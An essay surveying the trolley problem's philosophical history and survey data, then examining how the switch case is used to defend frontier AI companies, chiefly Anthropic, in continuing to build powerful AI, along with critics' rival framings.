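# The trolley problem as a framing for AI development

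## The trolley cases and the distinctions drawn from them

The trolley problem is a puzzle in moral philosophy about when a person may cause one death to prevent several. In the best-known version, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people think the bystander may turn it. Far fewer think a bystander may push a man off a bridge to stop the same trolley, although either act would kill one person and save five. The puzzle is to explain what moral difference justifies these judgments or, if there is none, why people judge the cases differently.

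A similar choice appears in arguments about artificial intelligence. Companies at the frontier of AI say that their technology could kill everyone, but they keep building it because, they say, someone less careful would otherwise get there first. On this account, the company resembles the person at the switch, who can't stop the danger and can only steer it somewhere less bad. How closely the two cases match depends on details that popular versions of the trolley problem often omit, such as whether the person making the choice was already driving the trolley.

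### The driver and the judge

In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, the British philosopher Philippa Foot (1967) imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track onto another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the track the tram enters will die. She compared the driver with a judge facing a mob that will kill five hostages unless he produces the culprit for a crime. Nobody knows who committed it, but the judge could frame an innocent man and have him executed. In both cases, one death would save five lives. Foot assumed that we would say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, but that most of us would be appalled if the judge framed the innocent man.

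Foot changed the judge's case so that a private person kills the innocent man and passes him off as the criminal. We are still horrified, so the judge's corruption of the courts cannot fully explain why his case seems different from the driver's.

An older answer, which Catholic thinkers use in arguments about abortion, is the doctrine of double effect. Foot stated it as the thesis that one may sometimes bring about "by oblique intention what one may not directly intend." People directly intend their ends and the means they choose to reach them, and obliquely intend what they merely foresee. The driver foresees the workman's death but does not need it, so if the man found a foothold on the side of the tunnel and clung on, the driver would not climb down and kill him with a crowbar. The judge does need his victim to die, and would have to find another way to kill him if he proved hard to hang.

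The doctrine excuses a foreseen but unintended harm only if the good at stake is large enough. Foot acknowledged this limit with the example of merchants who sold cooking oil they knew to be poisonous. The merchants did not intend the deaths, but they were still murderers, because earning a living cannot justify causing deaths, whether intended or only foreseen.

Foot had once found the arguments for double effect conclusive, but by 1967 she preferred to explain the cases by two kinds of duty. Negative duties, to refrain from harming people, are generally stricter than positive duties, to help them. The driver faces two negative duties, since he will injure someone on either track, and he should do the least injury he can. The judge would be injuring one man to help five others, so his negative duty conflicts with a positive one.

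Foot used a hospital case to separate her account from double effect. Five patients will live if the staff manufacture a certain gas, but making it releases lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who cannot be moved. His death would be a pure side effect, of no use to anyone. If the permissibility of acting depended on whether a death is aimed at or only foreseen, the staff would be permitted to make the gas, much as they may give a scarce drug to five patients rather than to one who needs all of it. Foot thought the two cases were surely different, because making the gas would injure the sixth patient to aid the other five.

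Foot's account also applies to threats. Suppose a tyrant will torture five people unless you torture one. On her view you may refuse, since the duty not to inflict injury is stricter than the duty to stop others from inflicting it. If only the numbers counted, anyone could make it your duty to do something terrible by threatening something worse. Still, Foot said she was not arguing that we may never injure one person to aid others "whatever the balance of good and evil", and she thought many people's judgments shift when a great many lives are involved.

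### The bystander, the footbridge and the loop

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson named the problem in a 1976 paper, "Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem", and found a gap in Foot's answer. The teaching notes *Thomson's Other Method of Trolley Cases* reproduce the three characters she used. Edward is the driver of the trolley. David is a transplant surgeon who could save five patients by cutting up one healthy person. Frank is a passenger whose driver shouted that the brakes had failed and then died of the shock. Edward will kill somebody whatever he does, but if Frank does nothing, he kills nobody and only fails to save five. If Frank turns the trolley, he harms one person to aid five, the same trade that Foot's ranking of duties seems to rule out for the surgeon. Yet Thomson supposed that anyone who thinks Edward may turn the trolley would think Frank may turn it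 too.

Nine years later, in *The Trolley Problem*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, Thomson (1985) replaced the passenger with a bystander. According to the philosopher Hallvard Lillehammer, in a collection of essays also called *The Trolley Problem*, she did so to remove any doubt about whether the agent had helped to set the trolley going. In the new version, known as the Switch case, someone is out for a stroll beside the track. The trolley's driver has seen five workmen ahead, stamped on the brakes, and fainted when they failed. The stroller can throw a switch to send the trolley onto a side track with one workman on it. Thomson held that the stroller may do so. She abandoned that verdict in a 2008 paper, which the philosopher Frances Kamm (2024) has examined.

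In the Footbridge case, which Thomson first used in 1976, you are standing on a bridge over the track beside a very large man who is leaning over the railing. Only a heavy weight in the trolley's path will stop it, and the man is the only heavy weight available. Everybody Thomson asked said that you may not push him onto the track.

Thomson introduced the Loop case in 1985. It adds a stretch of track to the Switch case, so that the side track curves round and rejoins the main line from the other end. A trolley turned onto the side track would come round and hit the five if the body of the one large workman there did not stop it. Thomson admitted that some people feel more uneasy about turning the trolley here, but she could not believe that a bit of extra track made a major moral difference. She concluded that the bystander may still turn it.

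### What separates the cases

**Killing and letting die.** Foot described letting something happen as forbearing to prevent it, which means not stopping a sequence of events already under way when one could. Letting a person die is allowing such a sequence to end in death, while killing is causing the death oneself. Someone who sends poisoned food to a starving village kills, while someone who sends nothing lets people die. Foot also mentioned, but set aside, a kind of allowing that amounts to enabling, in which a person removes an obstacle that was holding events back, such as by pulling out a plug and letting the water run.

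The distinction between doing and allowing harm is not simply the distinction between moving and keeping still. Thomson pointed out that a driver who just sits there kills the five, because he is driving the trolley into them, whereas a bystander who just stands there kills no one. She thought this was right but admitted that it is not easy to say why. The distinction also cannot settle the whole problem, because the agent does harm to the one person both at the switch and on the footbridge, as the teaching notes in the University of Colorado's *The Trolley Problem* point out.

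**Harming as a means and harming as a side effect.** A harm is a means when the agent's plan depends on it, and a side effect when the plan would work just as well without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* treats this contrast as central to every later version of the doctrine. Thomson proposed testing for it by imagining that the one person vanishes just before the agent acts, and checking whether the agent can still save the five. The agent can at the switch, because the side track would be empty, but not on the footbridge, because there would be nobody to push.

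However, permissibility doesn't match the results of the test. The sixth patient in Foot's hospital dies as a side effect, and Foot and Thomson both thought his death a serious objection to making the gas. The workman on the loop dies as a means, at least by the vanishing test, and Thomson thought the bystander could turn the trolley. A defender of double effect can dispute either verdict, though the one about the loop is easier to dispute.

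Thomson proposed that it matters morally whether an agent creates a new threat or redirects an existing one. In one of her cases, a ceiling is about to fall on five patients, and the only way to hold it up is to run a machine that will release lethal fumes into a sixth patient's room. She thought it plain that we may not run the machine. In another case, a heating system is already releasing the fumes, which are drifting toward the room of the five, and we can deflect them toward the room of the one. She thought we may do this, because the fumes will do harm in any case and we are arranging for them to harm fewer people. She called this permission a "distributive exemption" and admitted that she found it unclear why morality should contain one.

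Thomson's full rule is that one may redirect a threat from more people to fewer, provided that the means used do not themselves infringe a serious right of the few. The footbridge case shows why she needed this second condition. Pushing the man makes the trolley threaten him instead of the five, so it also redirects an existing danger. But toppling someone off a bridge infringes a serious right of his even if he lands unhurt. Turning a trolley onto a side track does not in itself infringe anyone's rights; if the trolley somehow missed the workman, the bystander would have done him no wrong.

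Promises can create such rights. In another of Thomson's cases, the Mayor has set out picnic tables on a disused side track, invited hospital patients to eat there and guaranteed that no trolley will ever come. She thought it obvious that this Mayor may not turn the trolley onto a patient eating lunch, and was surprised that some people disagreed.

It did not matter to her who had caused the danger. If a villain has set a trolley rolling toward five people, we may deflect it toward one. If the villain only says that he will bring a ceiling down on five people unless we gas one, we may not comply, even though his act would be worse than ours, because we would be killing the one with a threat we had created ourselves.

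| Case | If the agent does nothing | The one person's death | Does the agent redirect an existing threat? | Thomson's verdict in 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Kills five | Side effect | Yes | May turn |
| Switch | Lets five die | Side effect | Yes | May turn |
| Loop | Lets five die | Means | Yes | May turn |
| Footbridge | Lets five die | Means | Yes, by toppling a man | May not push |
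| Transplant | Lets five die | Means | No | May not operate |
| Hospital gas | Lets five die | Side effect | No | May not make the gas |

Even where Thomson held that the bystander may turn the trolley, she suspected that he wrongs the workman by doing so, because the workman never volunteered his life and the bystander makes that choice for him. This would explain why many people say that the bystander may turn the trolley but do not say that he must.

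Consequentialist theories hold that an act is right or wrong solely because of how good or bad its results are. Deontological theories hold that some acts are wrong even when they would lead to a better result. A rule against such an act is a moral constraint, which some writers call a deontological bar. A strict consequentialist sees no basic difference between the cases, as Lillehammer observes, and would save the five every time, other things being equal. Someone who thinks killing is always wrong faces no puzzle either, and would neither turn the switch nor push the large man. The puzzle arises for people who accept a constraint against killing but think it sometimes gives way.

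### How people answer

Thomson's evidence about what people think came from asking around. Larger samples are messier than her "everybody".

David Bourget and David Chalmers put both questions to professional philosophers in an online survey in October and November 2020. They invited 7,685 philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries and the rest chosen because they publish in English, and 1,785 (23%) completed it (Bourget and Chalmers 2023, *Philosophers on Philosophy*). According to the survey's website (PhilPeople, *Survey Results*), 63% accepted or leaned toward turning the trolley in the Switch case and 13% toward leaving it, while in the Footbridge case 22% favoured pushing and 56% were against.

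About a quarter of respondents to the Switch case chose neither to switch nor not to switch. Nearly 8% were undecided, 6% held that there is no fact of the matter, and 5% found the question too unclear to answer. The wording may be part of the reason, because the survey asked what one *ought* to do, while Thomson had asked what one *may* do. A handful of respondents wrote in that turning the trolley is permissible, which is Thomson's answer but matches neither of the survey's main answers. In departments comparable to those surveyed in 2009, PhilPeople found that support for switching was roughly steady, at 68% then and 66% in 2020, while opposition rose from about 8% to 12%.

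Only 31% of the philosophers accepted or leaned toward consequentialism, so roughly half or more of those who would turn the trolley must have a reason other than a general policy of producing the best result. Anyone who borrows the case therefore can't infer from agreement about the switch that people agree numbers settle moral questions.

The general public's answers come from a much bigger and less tidy study, *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (2020). Awad, Dsouza and colleagues collected them through Moral Machine, a website they had built mainly to explore the ethics of self-driving cars. Visitors to its "Classic" mode saw the switch, loop and footbridge cases in random order, in one of ten languages. Each case had two pictures and a short text about a man in blue and an empty boxcar rolling out of control, and visitors said what the man should do. The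 researchers kept only people who had answered all three cases and countries with at least 200 such people, leaving about 70,000 participants in 42 countries.

Averaged across countries, 81% would sacrifice the one person in the Switch case, 72% in the Loop case and 51% in the Footbridge case. The order was the same in all 42 countries. The percentages varied a good deal, with Americans much more willing to sacrifice the one than people in China or Japan. Acceptance was also higher in countries where people can easily leave old relationships and form new ones. The researchers suspect that approving of the sacrifice makes people look untrustworthy, and that this hurts them more where friends are hard to replace.

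The respondents were volunteers on a viral website. Of the 20,000 or so who filled in a questionnaire about themselves, three quarters were men and three quarters were under 32, so the percentages are a poor guide to what any country as a whole believes. The ordering is more reliable because it held in every country, and earlier studies with other samples had found much the same. The gap between 51% here and 22% among the philosophers deserves little weight because the samples and wording were so different, and none of these figures shows which answer is correct.

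### Why philosophers built the cases

A trolley case is something like a controlled experiment. The philosopher keeps the numbers at five against one, changes a single feature and checks whether the judgment changes. The loop case, for example, adds only a length of track. Psychologists adopted the method for the same reason. *Small-scale utilitarianism*, a study of a horticultural community in Nicaragua, explains that such variants let researchers isolate the factors that lead people to accept or reject a sacrifice.

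To get that control, the author has to stipulate away nearly everything else. The person at the switch has only two options, and knows that the five will die if the trolley runs on and the one will die if it turns. No help is coming, there is nobody to consult or time to consult them, and the choice doesn't affect how many trolleys run later. In Lillehammer's description of the style, a few actors choose between a few actions whose outcomes the author normally treats as fixed. Some philosophers object to the style itself. The same volume discusses Barbara Fried's complaint about its "intellectual hegemony" in moral philosophy, and includes an essay by Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless on how to reintroduce risk.

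Foot and Thomson knew that their cases left things out. Foot wrote that in real life it would hardly ever be certain that the man on the track would die. She recalled the shipwrecked sailors Dudley and Stephens, who killed and ate their cabin boy not long before they were rescued. She wanted the driver and the judge as analogies to help with a question about abortion, and apologised for the levity of her examples. Thomson kept adding "other things being equal", and warned that whoever throws the switch takes a moral risk because other things might not be equal. For example, the five might be gangsters who tied the one man to the side track. She ended her 1976 paper by advising that cases "have to be looked at individually."

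The cases can still be useful for thinking about real decisions, since a principle that holds across them may well apply elsewhere. But the verdict on the switch depends on what the case stipulates, so anyone who applies it to a real choice has to show that the choice has the stipulated features.

### Terms from the AI debate

A frontier AI company is one that trains the most capable general AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals people intend for it, including in situations its makers did not foresee. In the trolley comparison, a catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, caused by AI. Other serious harms, such as fraud, lost jobs and deadly accidents, do not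 count as catastrophes in this sense.

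## How the dilemma is applied to AI companies that keep building

Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, has defended its work at length in roughly the way a bystander might defend throwing the switch. None of the company statements quoted below mentions a trolley, so the mapping in the table is a reconstruction.

| In the Switch case | In the argument for continuing |
|---|---|
| The runaway trolley | The development of superintelligence, already under way at several companies and in more than one country |
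| The person at the switch | A careful frontier AI company, or the people who run it |
| The switch | The company's work at the frontier, including its models, its safety research and its influence on rivals and governments |
| The five | Everyone a catastrophe would strike if a less careful developer came first |
| The one | Everyone whom the careful company's own work puts at risk |
| Doing nothing | Staying out of frontier development, or leaving it, while rivals carry on |

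The rows for the five and the one fit worst. In the Switch case, the five and the one are different people, but a catastrophe would strike everybody no matter which company caused it. The same people are therefore on both tracks, and "five" and "one" have to stand for a larger and a smaller chance of the same disaster.

In Thomson's case, the workman on the side track can complain that he was safe until the bystander threw the switch. On the AI companies' account, nobody starts out safe, and a company that lowers the overall risk lowers it for everyone. In this respect the company has a better defence than the bystander, provided the risk really falls. The company has to estimate whether it will, while the bystander can see both tracks.

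### The argument in five premises

The argument for continuing can be set out as follows:

1. Someone will build superintelligence soon, whatever one company does.
2. A catastrophe is likelier if a less careful developer is first.
3. A careful company at the frontier can change who is first or how it is done.
4. The risk the company adds is smaller than the risk it removes.
5. Of two available acts, one may choose the less harmful.

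So a careful company may keep building.

The first four premises are factual claims, mostly forecasts. The fifth is a moral principle, and it is the only premise the Switch case seems to support.

Premise 3 contains an "or", which allows two different strategies. A company might try to reach superintelligence before its less careful rivals, or it might try to change how those rivals behave, for example by publishing safety methods that they copy. The second strategy could work even if the company never comes first.

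Invented figures can illustrate premise 4. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 40% if a less careful rival is first and 20% if the careful company is first. If the careful company stops, a rival will be first and the risk is 40%. If it continues, it has a one in four chance of winning, and the overall risk is a quarter of 20% plus three quarters of 40%, or 35%, so continuing looks five percentage points safer. But suppose that one more strong competitor makes everyone hurry, which raises the risk from a rival's system to 48%. The overall risk is then 41%, slightly higher than if the company had stopped, even though its own system is still much safer than its rivals'. The company can also lower the risk through influence. If it never wins but rivals copy enough of its safeguards to bring their risk down to 37%, continuing is still safer than stopping. So someone can accept the first three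 premises and still reject the conclusion, because they think the company adds more risk by speeding up the race than it removes.

Premise 5 is too broad. The transplant surgeon must also choose between two acts, one of which leaves fewer people dead, but hardly anyone thinks he may operate. A defender of the companies needs a premise closer to Thomson's rule, which permits redirecting an existing threat by means that don't infringe a serious right. The argument then depends on whether a company that trains a new model redirects a danger or creates one, and the table is built on the assumption that it redirects one.

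William Saunders proposes a stricter test in *Principles for the AGI Race*, which is that nobody should impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do.) An estimate of 35% against 40%, built from guesses, would satisfy premise 4 but fail this test.

### Anthropic's reasons

The closest match to the premises is in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explains why he and his colleagues founded the company. He had trained as a biologist and joined the field of AI in 2014, hoping that it would speed up medical research, but soon came to think it would also be dangerous. He thought the size of the risk depended on how developers trained, tested and restrained their systems, rather than being fixed like the odds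 in a roll of the dice. He also thought that a company that did these things well could make the overall risk from AI lower than if the company did not exist. These two claims are nearly the same as premises 3 and 4.

Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which other companies adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them and imitate its practices to compete for staff. He says he asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice decided their choice. After a few candidates have done so, he reports, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This is a plausible way to influence a rival, but the evidence here is Amodei's own account of his company's success.

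He also denies that the Race to the Top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, so he relies mainly on influence and much less on winning. He concedes that the two are hard to separate in practice, because a company has more influence when it leads, and a leading company speeds up the whole field. Premise 4 has to outweigh this drawback. Amodei thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy and says that the company has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. That shows some willingness to accept commercial losses for the sake of caution, but not that the world is safer than it would have been without Anthropic, which is much harder to know.

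Anthropic states the argument more briefly in its constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values it wants its models to have. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined the company to help with this work. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic calls its position a calculated bet. It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. Anthropic adds that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably be developing AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. The company therefore presents its work as the better of the options open to one company when others are building too, rather than as part of a good plan for the world.

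The "if" in that bet is premise 1, which Amodei defended in *The Adolescence of Technology*, from the same month. He describes humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI as "turbulent and inevitable". By powerful AI he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone on tasks for weeks, and can run as millions of copies. He thought it could be only one or two years away, though possibly much further.

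He gave two kinds of evidence. For a decade, AI systems had improved predictably as developers trained them with more computing power. AI was also already writing much of Anthropic's code and substantially speeding up its work on the next generation of models. This second piece of evidence fits poorly with premise 1, which is about what will happen *whatever one company does*. If Anthropic's own progress is part of the reason to expect powerful AI soon, then the timing depends partly on Anthropic. The long trend has less of this problem, or none, since many companies contributed to it.

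### Amodei's reply to a resignation

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of racing to superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". In posts quoted by the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*, Coxon also summarized the argument for continuing, despite having decided against it. Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes, but "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves".

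Four days later Amodei called for the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that refusing to build AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the field to authoritarian governments, but he also thought it reckless to rush. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and said explicitly that this did not mean halting training or technical progress. According to paddo, he told CNN the next day that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. They agreed about the danger but not the remedy, since Coxon had said the danger might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

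Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. He thought even an extra year or two, well spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei wants to keep building while slowing everyone down, himself included, which doesn't fit neatly into the bystander's choice between throwing the switch and leaving it alone. Once slowing down is possible, showing that continuing is better than quitting is no longer enough to justify continuing at the present speed, and Amodei doesn't claim that it is.

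By November Amodei was giving three reasons against stopping or pausing altogether, which he called "infeasible and undesirable": authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and AI can be built safely. Only the first reason fits the trolley problem. The benefits would be a reason to build AI even if Anthropic had no rivals, whereas the reason to throw the switch is to prevent a worse outcome. The whole strategy depends on the claim that AI can be built safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei tends to assert that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, without really arguing for it.

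The less careful rival also changes from text to text. In the constitution it is a developer less focused on safety, which could be another American company, while in the autumn essays it is often an authoritarian state. These rivals raise different fears, because a dictatorship might keep its AI under perfect control and use it to dominate everyone else. That would be terrible, but it isn't a catastrophe in the sense used here, because humans would still be in charge. An argument that begins with the risk of losing control of AI and ends with the risk of tyranny needs a separate premise for each, and an explanation of how a lead over OpenAI helps against China.

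### The other companies

There is less evidence that other frontier companies hold the argument, and it is more indirect. The clearest piece is an email Sam Altman sent Elon Musk in May 2015, some months before OpenAI was founded. Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. It contains premise 1 and a hint of premise 2, but a private message from 2015 can't establish why OpenAI continues in 2026.

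In reply to Amodei's September essay, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators, according to the text Reece (2026) reproduces in *Pacing the frontier*. Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, answered only "Dario is right", as Grech (2026) recounts in *Dario Is Right*. Neither man explained why his company should go on building in the meantime. In July, senior researchers from Google DeepMind were among the more than 1,000 people who signed an open letter on pacing, which warned that AI development could outrun our ability to control it. Their signatures show that they take the danger seriously, but not that they or their employer justify their work by pointing at rivals.

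Observers fill in the missing reasoning. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) describes people who keep saying that they should perhaps stop and then go back to work, convinced that they have no choice. David Krueger, a longtime AI risk researcher, similarly said in testimony published by openparliament.ca that the heads of the companies are desperate for something to step in and defuse the race, but generally don't believe that anything can. If these descriptions are right, premise 1 is the main reason the companies keep building. But these are outsiders' descriptions, and a company may also continue because it wants the money or thinks the danger is small.

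### Where people do say "trolley"

Explicit comparisons with the trolley problem don't necessarily favour the companies. A forum post titled *AI safety*, subtitled "the ultimate trolley problem", begins with the Footbridge case. It asks whether you would still push the man if you knew you would be convicted of murder and nobody would thank you. In its AI version, the trolley is AGI, on course to kill all humans. The post then turns to strong regulation and public pressure. Its scenario doesn't include the more careful developer who is central to the argument for continuing to build.

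Other writers use a different comparison. In *What Deontological Bars?*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses a dispute within the AI safety movement between people who want to help the least irresponsible companies win and people who would rather pause the race. He imagines one company whose product has a 90% chance of ending the world and a competitor with an 80% chance of taking it over. He then recalls a Twitter poll that asked people whether they would become a concentration camp guard if they expected to be only 90% as brutal as their average colleague. The essay *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs* quotes this passage.

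The prisoners would be better off with the gentler guard, so premise 5 seems to permit taking the job. Many people would still hesitate, because the guard takes part in the wrong he makes milder. A defender of the companies can fairly reply that camp guards are there to be brutal, while an AI company very much wants to avoid a catastrophe. Under the doctrine of double effect, the guard intends the harm, while the company at most foresees the risk of it. But that doesn't justify the company's work if the risk is too large for the good it hopes to do, just as not intending deaths doesn't excuse Foot's merchants for selling poisoned oil.

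### A permission or a duty

The argument's conclusion is that a careful company *may* keep building, but in Coxon's version, people at Anthropic believe they *must*. The difference is easy to miss in conversation, but it greatly affects what a company can say when someone asks it to stop.

If a company is only permitted to keep building, it would do nothing wrong by closing its frontier programme tomorrow. Thomson took the same view in 1985 of a bystander who leaves the switch alone. If the company has a duty to keep building, closing the programme would mean abandoning people it could have protected, and employees who resigned might have to answer for leaving. Establishing that duty would require changing premise 5 to say that one *must* choose the less harmful act. Strict consequentialists accept this stronger premise, but people who think turning the trolley is optional do not.

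Amodei's wording can be read as describing either a duty to build or a permission to build. "We must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" expresses a duty, though "we" could easily mean the democracies, which might meet that duty through export controls without any help from Anthropic. But in the same sentence he writes that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That promise fits a conditional permission well, but it could also fit a duty that lapsed once building did more harm than good.

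It is now less clear how firm the condition is. Anthropic has removed an earlier pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks of its models, according to The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026). That leaves Amodei's statement about what the company would do if it changed its mind. Under his September plan, outside evaluators would check whether a company keeps its commitments, report incidents and help to assess its models. He did not list stopping a project among their tasks, so the company itself still decides when it may no longer keep building.

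A company that sees itself as the careful one may find it hard to decide to stop. In *The Clause That Can't Fire*, Herbst (2026) argues that the AI companies are more afraid than ever and that their founding reasons keep them from stopping. This could happen because every sign that AI is more dangerous than people thought is a reason to stop, but also makes a careless rival look more frightening and the careful company more necessary. The reasoning is not illogical, but it does mean that a company should say in advance what evidence would change its mind, because otherwise bad news can always count in favour of going on.

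### The rival mapping

Advocates of a pause can use the same dilemma to argue the opposite. In their version, the trolley is the company's own development programme, continuing is the act that kills, and the switch is the decision to stop. The side track holds whatever would be lost by stopping, including the company's revenue and influence, but also people who would die waiting for treatments that AI might have found. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so on his estimate many people would be on the side track.

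The two mappings differ on what counts as doing nothing. The defender says a company does nothing when it leaves the frontier and lets rivals continue. The critic says a company that already has staff, data centres and a schedule of new models does nothing when it simply carries on. Both descriptions are plausible, and whoever chooses between them gains an advantage in the argument.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want the development of superintelligence stopped, supply the factual basis for the critics' mapping, though they don't mention trolleys. In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, on the website for their 2025 book, If Anyone Builds It, they doubt that any team using anything like modern methods could build a superintelligence without causing a catastrophe. If they are right, premise 2 fails, because both tracks end in catastrophe whoever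 builds it first. They add that even if safe development were possible, the present companies would bungle it, and that "the more cautious companies today are still reckless". They cite Anthropic as an example because it has altered its voluntary commitments.

The technical claim is much stronger than the other, and Amodei rejects it. In January he argued that the usual case for inevitable doom mistakes a loose argument about incentives for a proof. Researchers had found AI models to be messier and more humanlike than the single-minded goal-seekers in that argument, though he still thought a dangerous failure was a real possibility. His point gives critics reason to be less certain, but it doesn't show that careful development is safe enough. A critic could also drop the technical claim and keep the other one. If the most careful company is only slightly less likely to cause a catastrophe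 than its rivals, premise 2 is true but premise 4 has very little support.

A single company may not be able to divert the trolley by stopping, because its rivals can carry on, and this is a gap in the critics' mapping. Some critics reply that if a company worth billions shut itself down for fear of human extinction, the shock would make the public and employees at other companies take the danger seriously. That is possible, but no frontier company has tried it. Other critics mean a stop that binds every company, in which case governments, or the companies acting together, control the switch.

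In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation shapes what companies find profitable. This contradicts Amodei's use of "inevitable" in January, but not premise 1, which concerns only what a single company can prevent. Governments could stop the race together even if no company can stop it alone, but they may not choose to. Grech writes that within days of Amodei's call for pacing, President Trump rejected it, saying it would give China an advantage. His objection has the same form as the argument for a company to keep building, with the United States in the company's place.

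## Why the comparison persuades

A company's constitution for its AI model, a private email from 2015 and a president's objection to slowing down all contain roughly the same argument, which is appealing even without the word "trolley". Some of that appeal is deserved, and the rest comes from how the trolley story is built.

### What it gets right

When a company leaves the frontier, the danger remains. Its rivals carry on, some of its staff may join them, and it loses whatever influence it had on their practices. People who urge a company to quit can easily forget this, because the company's own share of the risk does fall to zero. It is hard to forget in the Switch case, because anyone who decides to walk past can see the five people on the track. Whether leaving is worse than staying depends on premise 4, but the story does show that somebody has to compare the two.

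Refusing to act to avoid responsibility can also seriously harm other people. In an experiment by the social psychologist Dries Bostyn, two volunteers were about to receive a painful electric shock unless the participant chose to give it to a third. As Bostyn recounts in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, one participant left the decision to fate and explained, "I did not want to be responsible for who was the victim." Under that policy, two people are shocked instead of one. But refusing isn't always squeamish. Foot thought you may refuse the tyrant's demand, even though people are harmed as a result.

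The trolley cases also leave room for regret. If Thomson was right that the bystander may turn the trolley and still wrongs the workman, then an executive can consistently say that a saner world would not be racing to build superintelligence while continuing to work on it. Critics may be right to call this hypocrisy, but the regret alone doesn't prove it.

### What the story leaves out

The comparison reduces a frontier company's many options to the bystander's two. The company could release its models later, train smaller ones, study the safety of other companies' systems, campaign for a binding limit, or promise to stop if its rivals do. Leaving these out reduces the choice to whether the company or somebody worse develops AI, and almost nobody would prefer somebody worse.

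*The Social Impact of Trolley Problems*, a forum post that isn't about AI companies, gives an example of such a false choice. An aeroplane's engines have failed, and the pilot can supposedly either crash onto a few houses or try for an empty landing zone with very little chance of reaching it. If only the number of lives matters, the pilot should aim for the houses, since there are more people on the plane. The post argues that a real pilot would never treat the houses as an option, and would use every skill to get everyone down without killing people on the ground.

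The same post describes a bystander who crosses a bridge every day. Each day the same five people are tied to the main track and a new stranger is tied to the other, and the bystander pulls the lever. Each pull saves a net four lives, but eventually nearly everyone is dead except the five, the bystander and the villain who ties people to the tracks. The story is far-fetched, but an AI company does face its choice again with every new model. Each model could be safer than what a rival would have released that month, and the whole series could still bring everyone closer to a catastrophe.

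The trolley story is also convenient because its outcomes are certain. In the post's counterexample, the driver has already arranged to switch tracks and plans to warn the one person with the horn, so a bystander who throws the switch again would send the trolley back toward the five. A company could make the same kind of mistake about a rival that was about to slow down. Psychologists have criticized this gap between trolley problems and real life for years. In *Revisiting External Validity*, Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014) argued that trolley problems often lack psychological realism, which limits what experimenters can infer from them about other situations. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (2025) used 13 dilemmas adapted from historical events, with uncertain consequences. One of them, whether to quit a job in a laboratory that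 tests on animals, is much closer to an AI researcher's position than the trolley problem is.

Finally, the person at the switch in Thomson's version is a passer-by who doesn't work for the railway and didn't lay the track. Putting an AI company in that position makes it look like a rescuer before anyone has asked how it came to be there.

The effect of such an image on what people want done is less certain. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report about crime in an invented city. Readers were more likely to favour policing and punishment if the report described crime as a beast preying on the city, and social reform if it described crime as a virus infecting the city. Gerard Steen and colleagues repeated the work in 2014, adding a version with no metaphor, and found no such effect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied the next year with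 new experiments in which the effect reappeared. An effect that depends this much on the details of the experiment is probably modest, so a well-chosen image is unlikely to explain most of the support for AI companies.

### The borrowed agreement

Most people in both of the large surveys approved of turning the trolley. Someone who describes an AI company as standing at the switch can draw on that approval from the start, but it is less stable than the surveys suggest.

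Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that people's judgments depended on which case they saw first, and that this effect was about as large among professional philosophers as among other people. Their follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, was larger and designed to give philosophers a better chance of resisting this effect. It tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated the Switch case and one other case, in random order, on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 meaning neither good nor bad. For some participants, the other case involved pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack in front of a runaway boxcar. For the rest, it involved pulling a lever that dropped someone in front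 of the boxcar.

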